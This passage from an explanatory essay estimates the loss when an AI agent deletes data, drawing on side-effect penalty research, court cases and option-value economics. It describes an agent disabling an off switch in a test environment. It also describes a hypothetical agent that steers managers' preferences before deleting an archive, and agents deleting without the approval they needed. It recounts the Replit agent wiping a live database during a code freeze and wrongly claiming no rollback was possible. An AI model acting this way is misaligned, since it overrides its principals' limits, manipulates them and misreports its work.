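The simple formula misses delayed effects. One of the rooms had a switch that would turn the agent off unless the agent disabled it within two steps. Waiting for one step still left time to disable the switch, so disabling it at once scored almost the same as doing nothing. In a version whose only auxiliary goal is staying switched on, the penalty for disabling the switch is 1. A comparison with actual shutdown would have given 250 at the settings Turner and colleagues used. An agent that cancels a backup contract could escape the penalty in the same way, because someone could still renew the contract the next day. The researchers fixed this by simulating several further steps of inaction before comparing the outcomes, and the agent then passed all five tests.

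The agent's behavior also depended on the baseline. When the researchers compared each outcome with the starting state, the agent blocked a pallet that was already moving, to keep things as they were. When they compared it with a world in which the agent had never acted, the agent took a vase off a conveyor belt, collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt to break. Comparing action with inaction at each step avoided both problems. The results were also sensitive to λ, since small values let side effects return and values above 1 kept the agent from ever finishing its task.

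The method has other weaknesses when used to estimate a loss, which is not what Turner and colleagues built it for. The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses, so that an agent has no incentive to escape being switched off, but an investigator would want to count only the losses. It also measures what the agent can do, which may differ from what the company can do. Because the goals are random, they give no special weight to things that people want, so losing a file of pure static that nobody can recreate could score as badly as losing a unique set of measurements.

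Later work addresses some of this. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) took the method from toy rooms to large, randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which simple rules produce complicated patterns. It found that a single random auxiliary goal was enough for the agent to avoid many side effects, though not all. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) replaces arbitrary goals with tasks the agent might plausibly receive next, and rewards the agent for keeping them achievable. This is closer to what an investigator needs, although someone still has to define the possible tasks. The paper also explains that a plain reward for reversibility doesn't work because some tasks require irreversible steps, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette.

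*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lets designers use any scoring function in place of the Q-values and adjusts λ while the agent runs. In return, it offers a long-run guarantee about how often bad outcomes occur. This guarantee could help an operator choose settings for an agent, but it cannot show whether a particular archive was valuable.

### What courts presume about a missing thing

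Courts have long had to value things that nobody can examine. In Armory v Delamirie, a 1722 case in the English Court of King's Bench, a chimney sweep's boy had found a jewel and taken it to a goldsmith's shop to learn what it was worth. The goldsmith's apprentice took out the stones while pretending to weigh it. The boy refused an offer of three halfpence and asked for the jewel back, but the apprentice returned only the empty socket.

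The boy sued the goldsmith and won. Members of the trade testified about the value of the finest jewel that would fit the socket. The Chief Justice told the jury to use that value unless the goldsmith produced the jewel and showed that it was of lower quality.

For the archive, this rule would set g at the highest figure that fits the surviving evidence. The folder's size, dates and list of sensors would correspond to the socket. If the best archive fitting that description were worth $400,000, the expected loss would double to $48,000.

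The comparison is imperfect because the goldsmith was answerable for stones that his own apprentice had taken, so his failure to produce them was itself suspicious. Even an honest operator cannot produce the recordings if the agent has erased the only copy. Only the argument about incentives still applies, which is that people who wrongfully create uncertainty about a loss should not profit from it.

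American federal courts follow a stricter rule for lost electronic information that a party should have preserved for a lawsuit. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, as amended in December 2015, applies if the party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the information and it cannot be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side's case, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure that harm. The judge must find that the party intended to deprive the other side of the information before presuming that it was unfavourable to that party, telling the jury that it may or must presume this, or deciding the case against that party.

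EDRM's *Rule 37*, which reprints the rule with its drafters' notes, gives the reasoning. People who destroy evidence to keep it out of court probably expected it to hurt them. Careless people lose helpful records as well as harmful ones, so carelessness doesn't suggest that the lost evidence was harmful. Several federal appeals courts had allowed the harsh inference for negligence, according to *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the legal journal *Judicature*. It also notes that the new rule leaves the law on physical evidence unchanged. In an earlier case about a car the plaintiff had failed to preserve, an appeals court held that dismissal could be justified even without bad faith, because the manufacturer could no longer defend itself. In *Hoffer v. Tellone*, a case about a missing video of police using a taser, a federal appeals court held that a judge or jury need only find the intent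 more likely than not.

To put the drafters' reasoning in numbers, suppose 20 per cent of old archives contain something damaging to the operator. If an agent picks folders by size and age, it deletes damaging and harmless archives equally often, so the probability that a deleted archive was damaging stays at 20 per cent. If an operator orders the deletion after receiving a legal claim, and operators do this four times as often when the contents are damaging, the probability rises to 50 per cent.

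Rule 37(e) concerns evidence, so it would not decide what the manufacturer can recover for the archive as property. It also does not apply to information lost before a duty to preserve it arose. It would matter if the recordings were also evidence, for example in a warranty dispute that had already begun. Even then, much would depend on who has to prove the harm, which the rule leaves to the judge because, as the drafters explain, it may be unfair to make people prove the importance of records that someone else lost.

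### The danger of overvaluing junk

A presumption like the one in Armory is likely to be wrong about most deleted folders. Suppose agents delete 100 folders like the sensor archive, of which 12 are worth $200,000 each and the rest are worth nothing. The true loss is $2.4 million. A court that presumed every folder was one of the valuable ones would put the loss at $20 million, more than eight times the true figure.

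Companies that expected such bills would hoard data and forbid their agents to delete anything. The drafters of Rule 37(e) described a similar reaction among litigants, who had been spending too much money and effort on preserving data because they feared severe sanctions under inconsistent standards.

It therefore seems reasonable to use an average value when the agent chose the folder by a neutral rule and the operator has handed over everything that remains. A figure near the top of the range is easier to justify if the operator destroyed the folder to hide its contents, or is withholding file lists or samples that would show what was in it. A figure between these two is also needed, because the people who could give a better estimate may sincerely value the archive less now that it is gone.

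### When the archive really was worthless

Sometimes the operator is right that the lost option was worthless. The clearest case is the deletion of a verified duplicate, because the surviving copy lets the company do everything it could do before. American courts reason the same way. The *Judicature* article cites a case in which someone destroyed backups of emergency calls, and the court found no wrongful destruction of evidence because other copies remained.

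The remaining copy needs to be verified because two folders with the same name can hold different files. An investigator can compare checksums, which are short codes computed from file contents, if the software recorded them before the deletion. The investigator should also confirm that the remaining copy opens. Two agents working separately could each delete one copy of a folder because the other copy still existed, leaving none.

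The gain g can also be close to zero when no duplicate exists. If the manufacturer could make equally good recordings in a week at little cost, losing the old ones hardly matters. Long considered the lack of a substitute essential to option value.

Expired data can be worthless too, such as login codes that have stopped working or temporary files that a program rebuilds every time it starts. But data can expire for one purpose and remain useful for another. A three-year-old price list is too old for a salesperson to quote from, though an analyst may need it to work out how customers responded when prices went up.

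## The claim that the principal would not have used the option

An operator can also defend the deletion by arguing that nobody at the company would have used the sensor recordings. This is a claim about u, the use probability, and it runs together three questions:

- Had anyone used the archive before?
- Did anyone plan to use it?
- Would anyone have used it later, given what they had learned by then?

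Only the last question is about u. The operator can usually answer the other two from access records and a few conversations, and the answers are some evidence of what would have happened later. But the engineer who thought of the fault detector had never opened the folder or planned to.

The right figure for u also changes with time. If several machines failed a year after the deletion in a way that the recordings would have helped to predict, an investigator would put u close to 1. If the company had closed the factory instead, u would be close to 0. These later figures are the ones to use for working out what the company actually lost. Judging whether the deletion was reasonable requires the figure that people could have defended when the recordings were deleted. An operator who always picks the lower of the two figures will understate losses in the long run.

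### What a record of non-use shows

Non-use is evidence that people did not need an option only if they had a real chance to use it. Suppose an investigator initially thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the company has a use for the archive, and that engineers who knew about the archive and had a use for it would have opened it within three years 80 per cent of the time. If the engineers did know about it, three years without anyone opening it lower the probability to about 8 per cent. If none of them had heard of it, they would have left it unopened whether or not the company had a use for it, so the probability stays at 30 per cent.

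The way the agent picks folders weakens the evidence further. If it looks for old folders that nobody opens, every folder it deletes will have a record of non-use. The valuable folders will have the same record as the worthless ones, so nobody can use the record to tell them apart.

### Options that people hope never to use

A backup, like a spare motor or a fire extinguisher, is worth keeping even though most owners never use it. Suppose an agent deletes the only backup of the manufacturer's order records. Let r be 0.95, and suppose there was a 1 per cent chance that the company would have needed the backup in the following year, in which case it would have saved $5 million. The expected loss is 0.95 × 0.01 × $5,000,000 = $47,500. This is about twice the expected loss from the sensor archive, although the company was 15 times as likely to use the archive.

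People turn to a backup when the original has failed, so g has to be the backup's value in that situation, not its value on an ordinary day, when it was worth almost nothing.

Quick replacement can make the loss small. If the company makes a new backup the same night, it goes without one for a day rather than a year, and the expected loss falls to about $130. The operator would then be right that the company was very unlikely to have needed the old one. This assumes that the old backup held nothing the live records lacked, such as overwritten versions of an order.

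### Preference for flexibility

Someone who values only what the company currently wants assumes that a set of options, which economists call a menu, is worth exactly as much as its best option. This is correct for people who know what they will want, but many people don't. For example, a person who is unsure whether they will want salad or steak for dinner may prefer to keep both available (Ahn and Sarver, 2021). *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) gives the standard account of this preference.

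The manufacturer could be in the same position. It can buy a ready-made fault detector or train its own on the archive. There is an 80 per cent chance that next year it will mainly want a detector that works straight away, and a 20 per cent chance that it will mainly want one it controls. The values below are invented and in thousands of dollars.

| What the company can do | If it wants speed (80%) | If it wants control (20%) | Expected value |
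|---|---|---|---|
| Only buy a detector | 100 | 40 | 88 |
| Only train its own | 60 | 90 | 66 |
| Either | 100 | 90 | 98 |

If the company had to choose today, it would buy the detector, and it will probably never train its own. Losing the archive still costs it 98 − 88 = 10, or $10,000. The loss estimate gives the same answer with r = 1, u = 0.2 and g = 90 − 40 = 50. Flexibility is therefore a reason not to set u to zero, but like Weisbrod's option value, it adds nothing more to the estimate. To benefit, the company only has to find out what it wants, whereas in the calculation of quasi-option value it has to test the recordings.

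Kreps showed which rankings of menus this kind of uncertainty can explain. If there are finitely many options and the person ranks all menus consistently, two conditions are enough. Adding options never makes a menu worse. And if adding certain options to a menu is no improvement, adding them is still no improvement once the menu has grown. Such a person ranks menus as if by the formula

V(M) = Σₛ max U(x, s), with the maximum taken over the options x in M

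where M is the menu, s runs over the person's possible future tastes, and U(x, s) is the value of option x to someone with taste s.

The words "as if" matter because the person need not have listed any of these tastes. Kreps reinterpreted the model in 1992 as one of unforeseen contingencies, according to Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*. Nehring (1999), in *Preference for Flexibility in a Savage Framework*, likewise traces the preference to people's expectation that something they have not foreseen will happen. So a manager who keeps an archive "just in case" may be rational even if they cannot say in case of what. But the theorem only tests whether someone's choices are consistent, so a hoarder who keeps every file would also satisfy both conditions, even if the files were useless.

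In Kreps's formula, making a taste twice as likely and halving what is at stake under it leaves the ranking of menus unchanged. A company's decision to keep a folder is therefore evidence about u × g, but not about either factor separately. Ahn and Sarver separate the two factors by combining people's choices among menus with what they later pick from those menus. The nearest equivalent for an investigator would be to compare the folders that staff kept with those they later opened.

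Ahn and Sarver also describe people who completely overlook a taste they later have. These people would make no effort to keep an option that they will later want. If nobody at the manufacturer foresaw wanting a fault detector, the company's failure to protect the archive is weak evidence about u.

People sometimes want fewer options. Dekel and colleagues extend the model to people who prefer commitment in some situations, as a dieter might prefer a restaurant with no desserts. A company may also be glad to lose a folder of customers' personal details, because its staff can no longer misuse them.

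### Doors that nobody would have opened

In Kreps's model, an option adds value only if the person might want it. Philosophers disagree about whether closing an option takes anything away from a person who would never want it.

One view, which goes back to Thomas Hobbes, is that people are free as long as nothing stops them from doing what they want, so a locked door does not restrict someone who does not want to go through it. Isaiah Berlin, a twentieth-century philosopher, thought that people are free only if all the relevant doors are open, including the ones they will never go through.

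The philosopher Philip Pettit explains Berlin's argument with two doors. Suppose you can choose between doors A and B, and someone locks B. On Hobbes's view, you are unfree if you wanted B. But you could then become free by teaching yourself to prefer A while B stays locked, just as a prisoner could become free by coming to like the cell. Berlin thought this absurd: "I need only contract or extinguish my wishes and I am made free."

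Jon Elster's 1983 book *Sour Grapes* is about this kind of adaptation. The title refers to the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster distinguishes an unnoticed change like the fox's from a deliberate effort to want what one can have. He doubts that satisfying people's wants is a good measure of their welfare if they have those wants only because they lacked alternatives. The experiments on rejected household goods and art prints suggest that people adapt in this way, though only a little.

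Someone who thinks that only wanted options matter can reasonably reply that we should disregard wants that changed because an option closed, and count only those that people had for independent reasons. If the manufacturer decided years ago never to sell its data, and would have stuck to that, then losing the chance to sell the recordings did it no harm, and its lack of interest in selling is not an adaptation to the deletion. Counting every closed option also has odd results, because any action an agent takes closes countless trivial ones. Berlin can avoid this by counting only relevant options, but then someone has to decide which ones are relevant.

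This reply seems enough to defeat a claim for money, because if u really was zero, and would have been zero whatever the agent did, then r × u × g is zero too. But the reply does not defeat the complaint that the agent made a choice that belonged to the company. An investigator can report that complaint alongside the estimate without putting a price on it.

In a 2011 article, Pettit argued that Berlin should have gone further. He reasoned that you can't make yourself free by flattering a doorkeeper into leaving a door open, just as you can't by adapting to a locked one. He concluded that you are free only if nobody has the power to lock the door at will. On this view, an agent with standing permission to delete any folder reduces the company's freedom, even if it never deletes one.

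### When the agent has shaped what the principal wants

An agent that works for a company for months can influence what people there want. Suppose the storage agent also writes the manufacturer's weekly data reports. It lists the sensor archive under "legacy files", leaves it out of search results and recommends the ready-made detector whenever someone asks about faults. The managers lose interest in the archive as a result, so when the agent deletes it, the operator can truthfully report that nobody wanted it.

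Suppose the managers would have put u at 0.15 before these reports and at 0.03 afterwards. With r and g unchanged, the expected loss falls from $24,000 to $4,800. The lower figure may be an accurate forecast of what these managers would have done, but using it would let the agent's earlier conduct reduce the apparent harm of its later conduct.

Turner and colleagues got the best results in their simulated rooms by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. That baseline would not reveal the problem here, because the managers had already lost interest by the time of the deletion. An investigator would need to estimate what the managers would have wanted if the agent had described the archive fairly from the start.

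Some influence is legitimate. If the agent had correctly reported that half the sensors were faulty, the managers would have had a good reason to lose interest, and the lower u would be correct. The investigator therefore has to check what the agent told people and whether it was accurate. It also helps to ask whether the managers would still hold their opinion after seeing what the agent left out.

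The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* describes another tradition that supports this caution. On the "positive" conception of liberty, being free means being in control of your own choices. A person can therefore be unfree even when nothing blocks their options, for example if they are in the grip of a passion they would rather be rid of. A manager whom the agent has misled similarly lacks some control over their choices, even though nobody has blocked their options.

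### When people say "they would have agreed anyway"

A similar defence to "they would not have used it" is "they would have agreed if we had asked". English courts have long dealt with this second defence because fiduciaries often raise it. A fiduciary is someone, such as a trustee or company director, who must act loyally for another person. Fiduciaries must hand over any profit they make from their position unless the principal gave fully informed consent to their keeping it.

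In *Rukhadze and others v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another* (2025), the UK Supreme Court had to decide whether to relax this rule. After a wealthy Georgian businessman died in 2008, a company called SCPI began helping his family to find and defend assets around the world. Three men who worked on the project decided to win the contract for themselves and disparaged SCPI to the family. They left in 2011 and reached their own agreement with the family the next year. The trial judge put their net profits at $179 million and let them keep 25 per cent for their work and skill, so they had to pay $134 million plus interest.

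The men argued that they should give up only the profits they would not have made if they had behaved properly, and that by resigning earlier they could have made the same money without any breach. All seven justices rejected the appeal, as Middleton and Graves (2025) note in *No Causation Defence for Self-Interested Fiduciaries*. Lord Briggs, who gave the leading judgment, explained that a fiduciary cannot avoid liability by arguing that the principal would have consented if asked. His practical reason was that such arguments depend on hypothetical facts that the fiduciary probably knows more about than the principal does. They would also weaken the incentive to ask first, since a fiduciary could go ahead and argue about consent later.

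The rule applies even if the principal had no use for the thing. Lord Leggatt, who agreed with the result for different reasons, discussed an 1862 case about a ship's captain who could not find anyone to pay a suitable rate for carrying cargo. The captain bought coal, paid the freight on it himself and sold it at the destination. The shipowner was entitled to the profit, although there is no sign that the owner would have traded in coal.

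*Murad v Al-Saraj* (2005) shows how strict the rule can be. According to a summary by the barristers at Maitland Chambers, *Aysha Mohammed Murad & Layla Mohammed Murad v Hashim Al-Saraj*, Al-Saraj proposed to two sisters that they buy a hotel together for £4.1 million and split any profit on resale equally. He was supposed to contribute £500,000 in cash, but £369,000 of it was a secret commission from the seller. The trial judge found that the sisters would still have gone ahead if they had known the truth, but would have insisted on a smaller share for him. The Court of Appeal nevertheless made him give up his entire profit, subject to any allowances, by a majority of two to one.

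Suppose that Al-Saraj and the sisters split a resale profit of 100 equally, and that honest bargaining would have given the sisters 70. The sisters lost 20, but Al-Saraj had to pay them 50. In *Rukhadze*, Lord Leggatt called this result irrational. There was only one profit to divide, so Al-Saraj could not have gained more from the deception than the sisters lost. Lord Briggs defended the strict rule as a deterrent.

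Lord Leggatt would ask what would have happened without the breach, for gains as well as losses. Yet he too thought it irrelevant whether the principal would have consented. A fiduciary must not exploit the principal's property or opportunities without consent, but has no duty to ask for it. The comparison should therefore be with what would have happened if the fiduciary had left the property or opportunities alone.

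These cases apply only partly to an agent that deletes a folder. The storage operator may have a contract with the manufacturer without owing it any fiduciary duty. More importantly, the strict rule applies to profits. If an operator who did owe such a duty had let the agent sell a copy of the recordings for $50,000, the operator could not defend itself by showing that the manufacturer would never have sold them. But a deletion may earn the operator nothing, and then the manufacturer can only ask for compensation.

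Compensation does depend on what would have happened otherwise. In *Target Holdings v Redferns*, a 1995 case that Lord Leggatt describes, solicitors paid out a lender's money before the borrower had provided security for the loan. The borrower provided it later, then defaulted. The solicitors argued that the lender would have lost the same amount if they had waited, and the House of Lords held that proving this would defeat the claim. An operator who wants to reduce the compensation for the archive is likewise entitled to argue that u was low.

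An investigator should consider the claim that "they would have agreed" only when estimating the loss. If a company's rules required a manager's approval before any deletion, an agent that deleted something without approval broke those rules, even if the manager would have approved. Otherwise an agent that is good at predicting approval would never need to ask for it.

### Evidence that supports a low figure

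Operators will often be right that u was low, since companies keep a lot of data that nobody looks at again. The most convincing evidence is a decision made before the deletion by someone who knew what the archive contained. For example, an engineer might have considered training a fault detector the year before, examined a sample of the recordings and written that new ones would be better. That would be much more direct evidence about u than an empty access log.

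Past occasions when the principal could have used the option but didn't are also good evidence. If the company's team knew about the archive but used other data for a project on machine faults, they probably would not have used the archive for the next project either. An investigator should first check that the team could open the files, which is a question about r.

What people would pay to keep the option is also informative. A well-informed manager who refused to spend $500 a year on storage presumably thought another year's access was worth less than that. As with Kreps's menus, this is evidence about u × g rather than u alone. It is weak evidence if the refusal came from a department that paid for storage but would not have benefited from the recordings.

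When nobody had considered the archive itself, rates of use for similar folders can help to estimate u, if the sample is large enough. If each folder had a 15 per cent chance of use, ten folders in a row would still go unused about 20 per cent of the time, so ten unused folders are little reason to reject u = 0.15. If staff had opened none of 300 similar folders, a figure above about 1 per cent would be hard to defend. Staff must have known about the folders and been able to search them, and the sample must cover a period as long as the company could have kept the archive. A folder of recordings from working machines should not go into the same sample as old holiday rotas just because both are large and five years old.

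## The claim that the option could never have been reached

A company cannot lose an option that was already gone. If the disk that held the sensor recordings had failed a month before the agent deleted the folder, the deletion took no option away from the manufacturer. An operator who says "we could never have got at it anyway" may be describing a case like this. The claim lowers r in the loss estimate, because r depends on what would have been possible if the agent had not acted.

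Agents rarely act only once, so "had the agent not acted" can mean several things. Suppose the storage agent removes an old user account on Monday, and with it the only key that decrypts the archive. On Wednesday it deletes the folder. The operator correctly points out that the recordings were already unreadable on Wednesday morning.

### Choosing a baseline

To estimate r, an investigator has to pick a baseline situation to compare with what actually happened. In this invented example, u is 0.15 and g is $200,000, as before.

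| If the agent had | What would have become of the archive | r | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Done nothing all week | It stays readable unless the disk or format fails | 0.8 | $24,000 |
| Cleared the storage carefully | It moves to cheaper storage, with a small risk of a bad copy | 0.78 | $23,400 |
| Stopped just before the deletion | It stays locked, and someone might still find the key | 0.02 | $600 |

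The operator relies on the last row and treats the missing key as a fact about the archive, when the agent itself had removed the key two days earlier.

The first row shows the loss from everything the agent did that week. The second helps show who was responsible. If a manager had told the agent to wipe the disks so the company could sell them, even a careful agent would have destroyed the archive, and the instruction would have caused the loss.

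Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. If the agent did nothing, the car would crash, so spilling coffee on the seats counts as harmless by comparison. A storage agent responsible for paying the storage bill could escape blame in the same way, because the provider would have erased the archive if the agent had done nothing. Comparing the outcome with what careful work would have produced avoids this, but someone has to decide what careful work would have been. Krakovna and colleagues suggest "following the road" as a better baseline for the car, but admit that such baselines are hard to define in general.

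### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues, who worked at the AI company DeepMind, wanted to train agents to avoid needless damage. Their measure starts with how easily an agent can get from one state of the world, x, to another, y:

R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ], with the maximum taken over everything the agent could do

Here N is the number of steps the agent needs to reach y, E is the average over chance events, and γ is a discount of at most 1. If γ is 1, R is the best achievable probability of ever reaching y. A smaller γ penalises delay, which suits a company that needs its files soon. With γ = 0.9 per week, a recovery that takes six weeks scores 0.53.

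Relative reachability is the average drop in R across all states:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0), summed over every state x in S

where s is the actual state, s′ is the baseline and |S| is the number of states. The max(…, 0) means that states which became easier to reach do not offset those which became harder.

Suppose the sensor archive has only four possible states: readable, used to train a detector, locked (the files exist but the key is gone) and deleted. With γ = 1, the relevant values of R are:

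| Starting from | Readable | Detector trained | Locked | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Locked | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Deleted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the agent had done nothing, the archive would still be readable. The deletion scores (1 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.75 against that baseline, but only (0 + 0 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.25 against the moment just before the final step, when the archive was locked. The later baseline leaves out two-thirds of the damage, including the lost detector, and counts only the loss of a locked folder that was no use to anyone.

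A late baseline causes no error if the investigator applies it to every step. Removing the key scores 0.5 and deleting the folder scores 0.25, for a total of 0.75. Krakovna and colleagues prefer a version of the measure that works step by step. The error comes from examining only the last step, which is tempting because the deletion is what people notice.

Delayed effects can still be missed, as they were with the simple form of Turner and colleagues' penalty. To address this, they simulated inaction up to a single later moment. Krakovna and colleagues point out that this misses any effects after that moment, and instead add up the effects at all later times, giving distant ones less weight. For the archive, an investigator would need to trace what each of the agent's steps led to.

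Krakovna and colleagues also tested a cruder measure, based only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline. It gives every irreversible action the maximum penalty, so breaking one vase counts the same as breaking a hundred. In a room like the one Turner and colleagues used, pushing the crate either way made the exact starting position unreachable. The crude measure therefore gave the agent no reason to keep the crate out of the corner, and it failed with every baseline. Relative reachability led the agent to take the slightly longer, safer route. An operator who argues that "we could never have restored the system exactly as it was, so the later deletions made no difference" makes the mistake of treating all irreversible losses as equal.

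The experiments used only very small simulated worlds, and the exact calculation becomes impractical in larger ones. The measure also counts every state equally, although people care about some far more than others. Krakovna and colleagues suggest adding weights. The loss estimate uses u × g as the weight.

### The Replit database

The estimate has so far assumed that the agent's action left no way back. If some chance of recovery remains, the loss depends on the difference between the two probabilities:

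expected loss = (r − r_after) × u × g

If a forensic laboratory has a 0.3 chance of recovering the sensor archive, the loss is (0.8 − 0.3) × 0.15 × $200,000 = $15,000, plus the laboratory's fee. People can therefore understate a loss by claiming that an option was unreachable before the agent acted or is still reachable now. In July 2025, an agent made the opposite mistake.

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, had worked for nine days with Replit's AI agent on an application for a database of business contacts, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a blog post about the incident. Replit is a platform on which users describe what they want and the agent writes and runs the code. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which was meant to stop all changes to the live system, but the agent deleted the live database anyway. Dhaka Stream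 reports that the database held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies.

Fortune reports that when Lemkin questioned the agent, it admitted running commands without permission and said it had "destroyed months of work in seconds". He asked about a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved version. In a post that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that the agent had said a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He added, "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work."

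Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and confirmed that the company had backups. He offered Lemkin a refund, according to SFist. Replit also began to separate development databases from live ones, and started work on a mode in which users can plan with the agent without it changing anything.

Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered the data himself, while the blog post credits Replit. Lemkin thought the agent might have made up its answer or not known that recovery was possible. Most of the public account comes from his own posts and screenshots, although Masad confirmed the deletion. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an incident page that includes AI-generated text, still describes the loss as permanent, even though the data were recovered.

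Lemkin could have checked the agent's statement against Replit's documentation. According to a passage that The Stack quotes, a rollback covers database changes but also discards everything done since the saved version, including the user's own edits. Masad's phrase "one-click restore" therefore described the effort accurately, but the user could still lose recent work.

A false report of permanent loss can also cause a real one. If Lemkin had believed the agent and spent a month rebuilding, a rollback would have wiped out that month's work. In other cases, the backup might expire while everyone assumes it doesn't exist. Lemkin told Fortune that, knowing what he knows now, he would have challenged the agent's claim.

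False reassurance that data can be recovered is just as possible. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiment, Safari users who reopened a closed tab got the page back with an empty text box. Any claim that data can or can't be recovered is a prediction until someone tries to recover it. The safest test is usually to restore the data into a separate copy, so that a failed attempt doesn't overwrite anything, and then to count the records and open some of them. A full recovery of Lemkin's database would have had to contain all 1,206 executives.

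### How courts treat a lost chance

Often nobody can run such a test because the only copy is gone. Courts face a similar problem when someone has lost a chance at something they might not have obtained anyway.

The English Court of Appeal's *Chaplin v. Hicks* (1911) arose from a competition for acting jobs. Hicks, an actor and theatre manager, received about 6,000 photographs from women who applied. Newspaper readers voted for 50 finalists, and Hicks was to choose 12 of them. Chaplin came first in her district, but the letter inviting her to meet Hicks in London reached her in Dundee on the day of the appointment. He picked the winners from the other 49.

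A jury awarded her £100. Hicks argued that she should get a token sum, since she might not have won and the choice of winners was his. Her average chance was about one in four, and the judges held that the difficulty of valuing it did not excuse him from paying. If her chance was 12 in 50, an award of £100 implies that a job was worth about £417 to her. The jobs paid £3 to £5 a week for three years, or £624 on average. The jury did not explain its figure, but it looks plausible if she could have earned something elsewhere.

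One judge noted that a chance could be so slim that a shilling in damages would be enough. On the same figures, Chaplin's chance was worth less than a pound when she was one of 6,000. The judgment also mentions an American case where a carrier failed to deliver an entry for a prize. A member of the prize committee testified that the entry would have lost anyway, and the owner got only nominal damages. An operator with equally direct evidence could defend a very low r.

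In *Gregg v. Scott* (2005), the House of Lords refused, by three votes to two, to award damages for a lost chance in a medical case. Dr Scott had negligently told Malcolm Gregg that a cancerous lump under his arm was harmless. Treatment started nine months late, and Gregg's chance of surviving for ten years without the disease fell from 42 to 25 per cent. His claim failed because his chance had been below half from the start, so he could not show that the delay had probably changed the outcome.

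Lord Hoffmann, one of the majority, reasoned that the course of a disease has a definite cause even if nobody knows what it is, so the patient must prove that the doctor's mistake was probably that cause. Uncertainty about what another person would have chosen is different, and courts sometimes award damages for a lost chance of a favourable choice. He also noted that most such cases involve money, where the chance resembles property, such as a lottery ticket.

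Lord Nicholls, dissenting, thought it irrational to compensate a patient who loses a 55 per cent chance of recovery but not one who loses a 45 per cent chance. If 100 patients were in Gregg's position, the delay would mean 17 fewer survivors on average, yet none of the 100 could claim for the lost chance. Lord Nicholls acknowledged the opposing argument that paying all of them a fraction would give too little to the 17 and something to 83 people whom the delay had not harmed in this way. The legal scholar Robert Stevens also objected to Lord Hoffmann's distinction. In *Gregg v Scott*, written on the day of the judgment, Stevens (2005) quoted an old judicial remark that the state of a man's mind is as much a fact as the state of his digestion.

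Whether the sensor files were readable is a question of past physical fact, so an English court would probably treat it as all or nothing. If r, the probability that they were readable, is 0.8, the court would treat the files as readable, and the loss would be $30,000 instead of $24,000. If r is 0.4, the loss would be zero instead of $12,000. An operator who persuades people to lower r from 0.8 to 0.4 only halves the estimated loss, but may escape liability altogether.

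The same approach can affect u. According to Lord Hoffmann, claimants who rely on what they themselves would have done must show that they probably would have done it. A manufacturer with u = 0.15 might therefore struggle to claim for a detector it says it would have built, but do better by claiming that another company might have bought the recordings. These rules decide who has to pay, so an investigator who wants to know the size of the loss should keep the probabilities as they are.

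Lost evidence makes the all-or-nothing rule harsher. Lord Hoffmann discussed an earlier case in which a boy broke his hip and the hospital failed to diagnose it for five days. The boy lost because he could not prove that enough blood vessels had survived the fall to save the joint, and he lacked that proof partly because the hospital had not examined him. The chimney sweep's boy in Armory won, but in that case the goldsmith had certainly taken something and only its value was in question. An agent that deletes an archive can likewise destroy the evidence of whether anyone could have read it.

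### Directors who said their company could not pay

An option can also seem out of reach because nobody tried very hard to reach it. *Irving Trust Co. v. Deutsch* (1934), a case in the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, concerned Acoustic, a radio and phonograph maker that needed access to patents held by the De Forest Radio Company. In 1928 Acoustic had the chance to buy 200,000 De Forest shares for $100,000, along with four of the nine seats on De Forest's board.

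Acoustic's president, Deutsch, reported that he could not raise the money. The directors accepted the offer in the company's name, on the understanding that they would buy the shares themselves if the company still could not pay. Several of them and some associates bought the shares and sold them at a large profit. Acoustic later went bankrupt, and its trustee sued for those profits. The directors answered that the company could never have afforded the deal.

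The court was suspicious of the claim that Acoustic could not pay. Deutsch owed Acoustic $125,000, more than the price of the shares, and nobody had tried to collect it. The company also had substantial bank credit less than two weeks after the final payment for the shares. Even so, the court accepted the trial judge's finding that Acoustic had lacked the money. It still ordered Deutsch, two other directors and the agent who had negotiated the offer to account for their profits. It reasoned that directors who could use this excuse would be tempted not to do their best for the company, since they could take the opportunity themselves if the company failed to pay.

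Like the ruling in *Rukhadze*, this one concerns profits, so it would not by itself make an operator pay for a deleted archive. The court's reasoning about incentives is still useful. Suppose the operator says the manufacturer could never have opened the recordings because it no longer had the right software. An investigator should find out who let the licence lapse, what a new one would have cost, and whether anyone looked for another program. If the operator was responsible for keeping the files readable, r may be low because of the operator's own neglect.

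### When the option really was out of reach

The best evidence for a low r is that someone tried to use the option before the agent acted and failed. An engineer's message from the previous year saying that the files would not open, even with the right software, is hard to dismiss. A scheduled deletion can also be good evidence. If the company's software was going to erase the folder on Friday and nobody would have stopped it, an agent that deleted it on Wednesday took away only two days of access. The obstacle can also be legal, for example if the recordings belonged to a supplier who had withdrawn permission to use them.

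Without evidence about the archive itself, an investigator can test similar folders. Suppose ten folders of the same age and format all open. If each had only a 0.4 chance of being readable, independently of the others, all ten would open about once in 10,000 tries, so r = 0.4 would be hard to defend. However, folders on the same disk tend to fail together, so ten from one disk are weaker evidence than ten from different disks.

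### Three modest reductions

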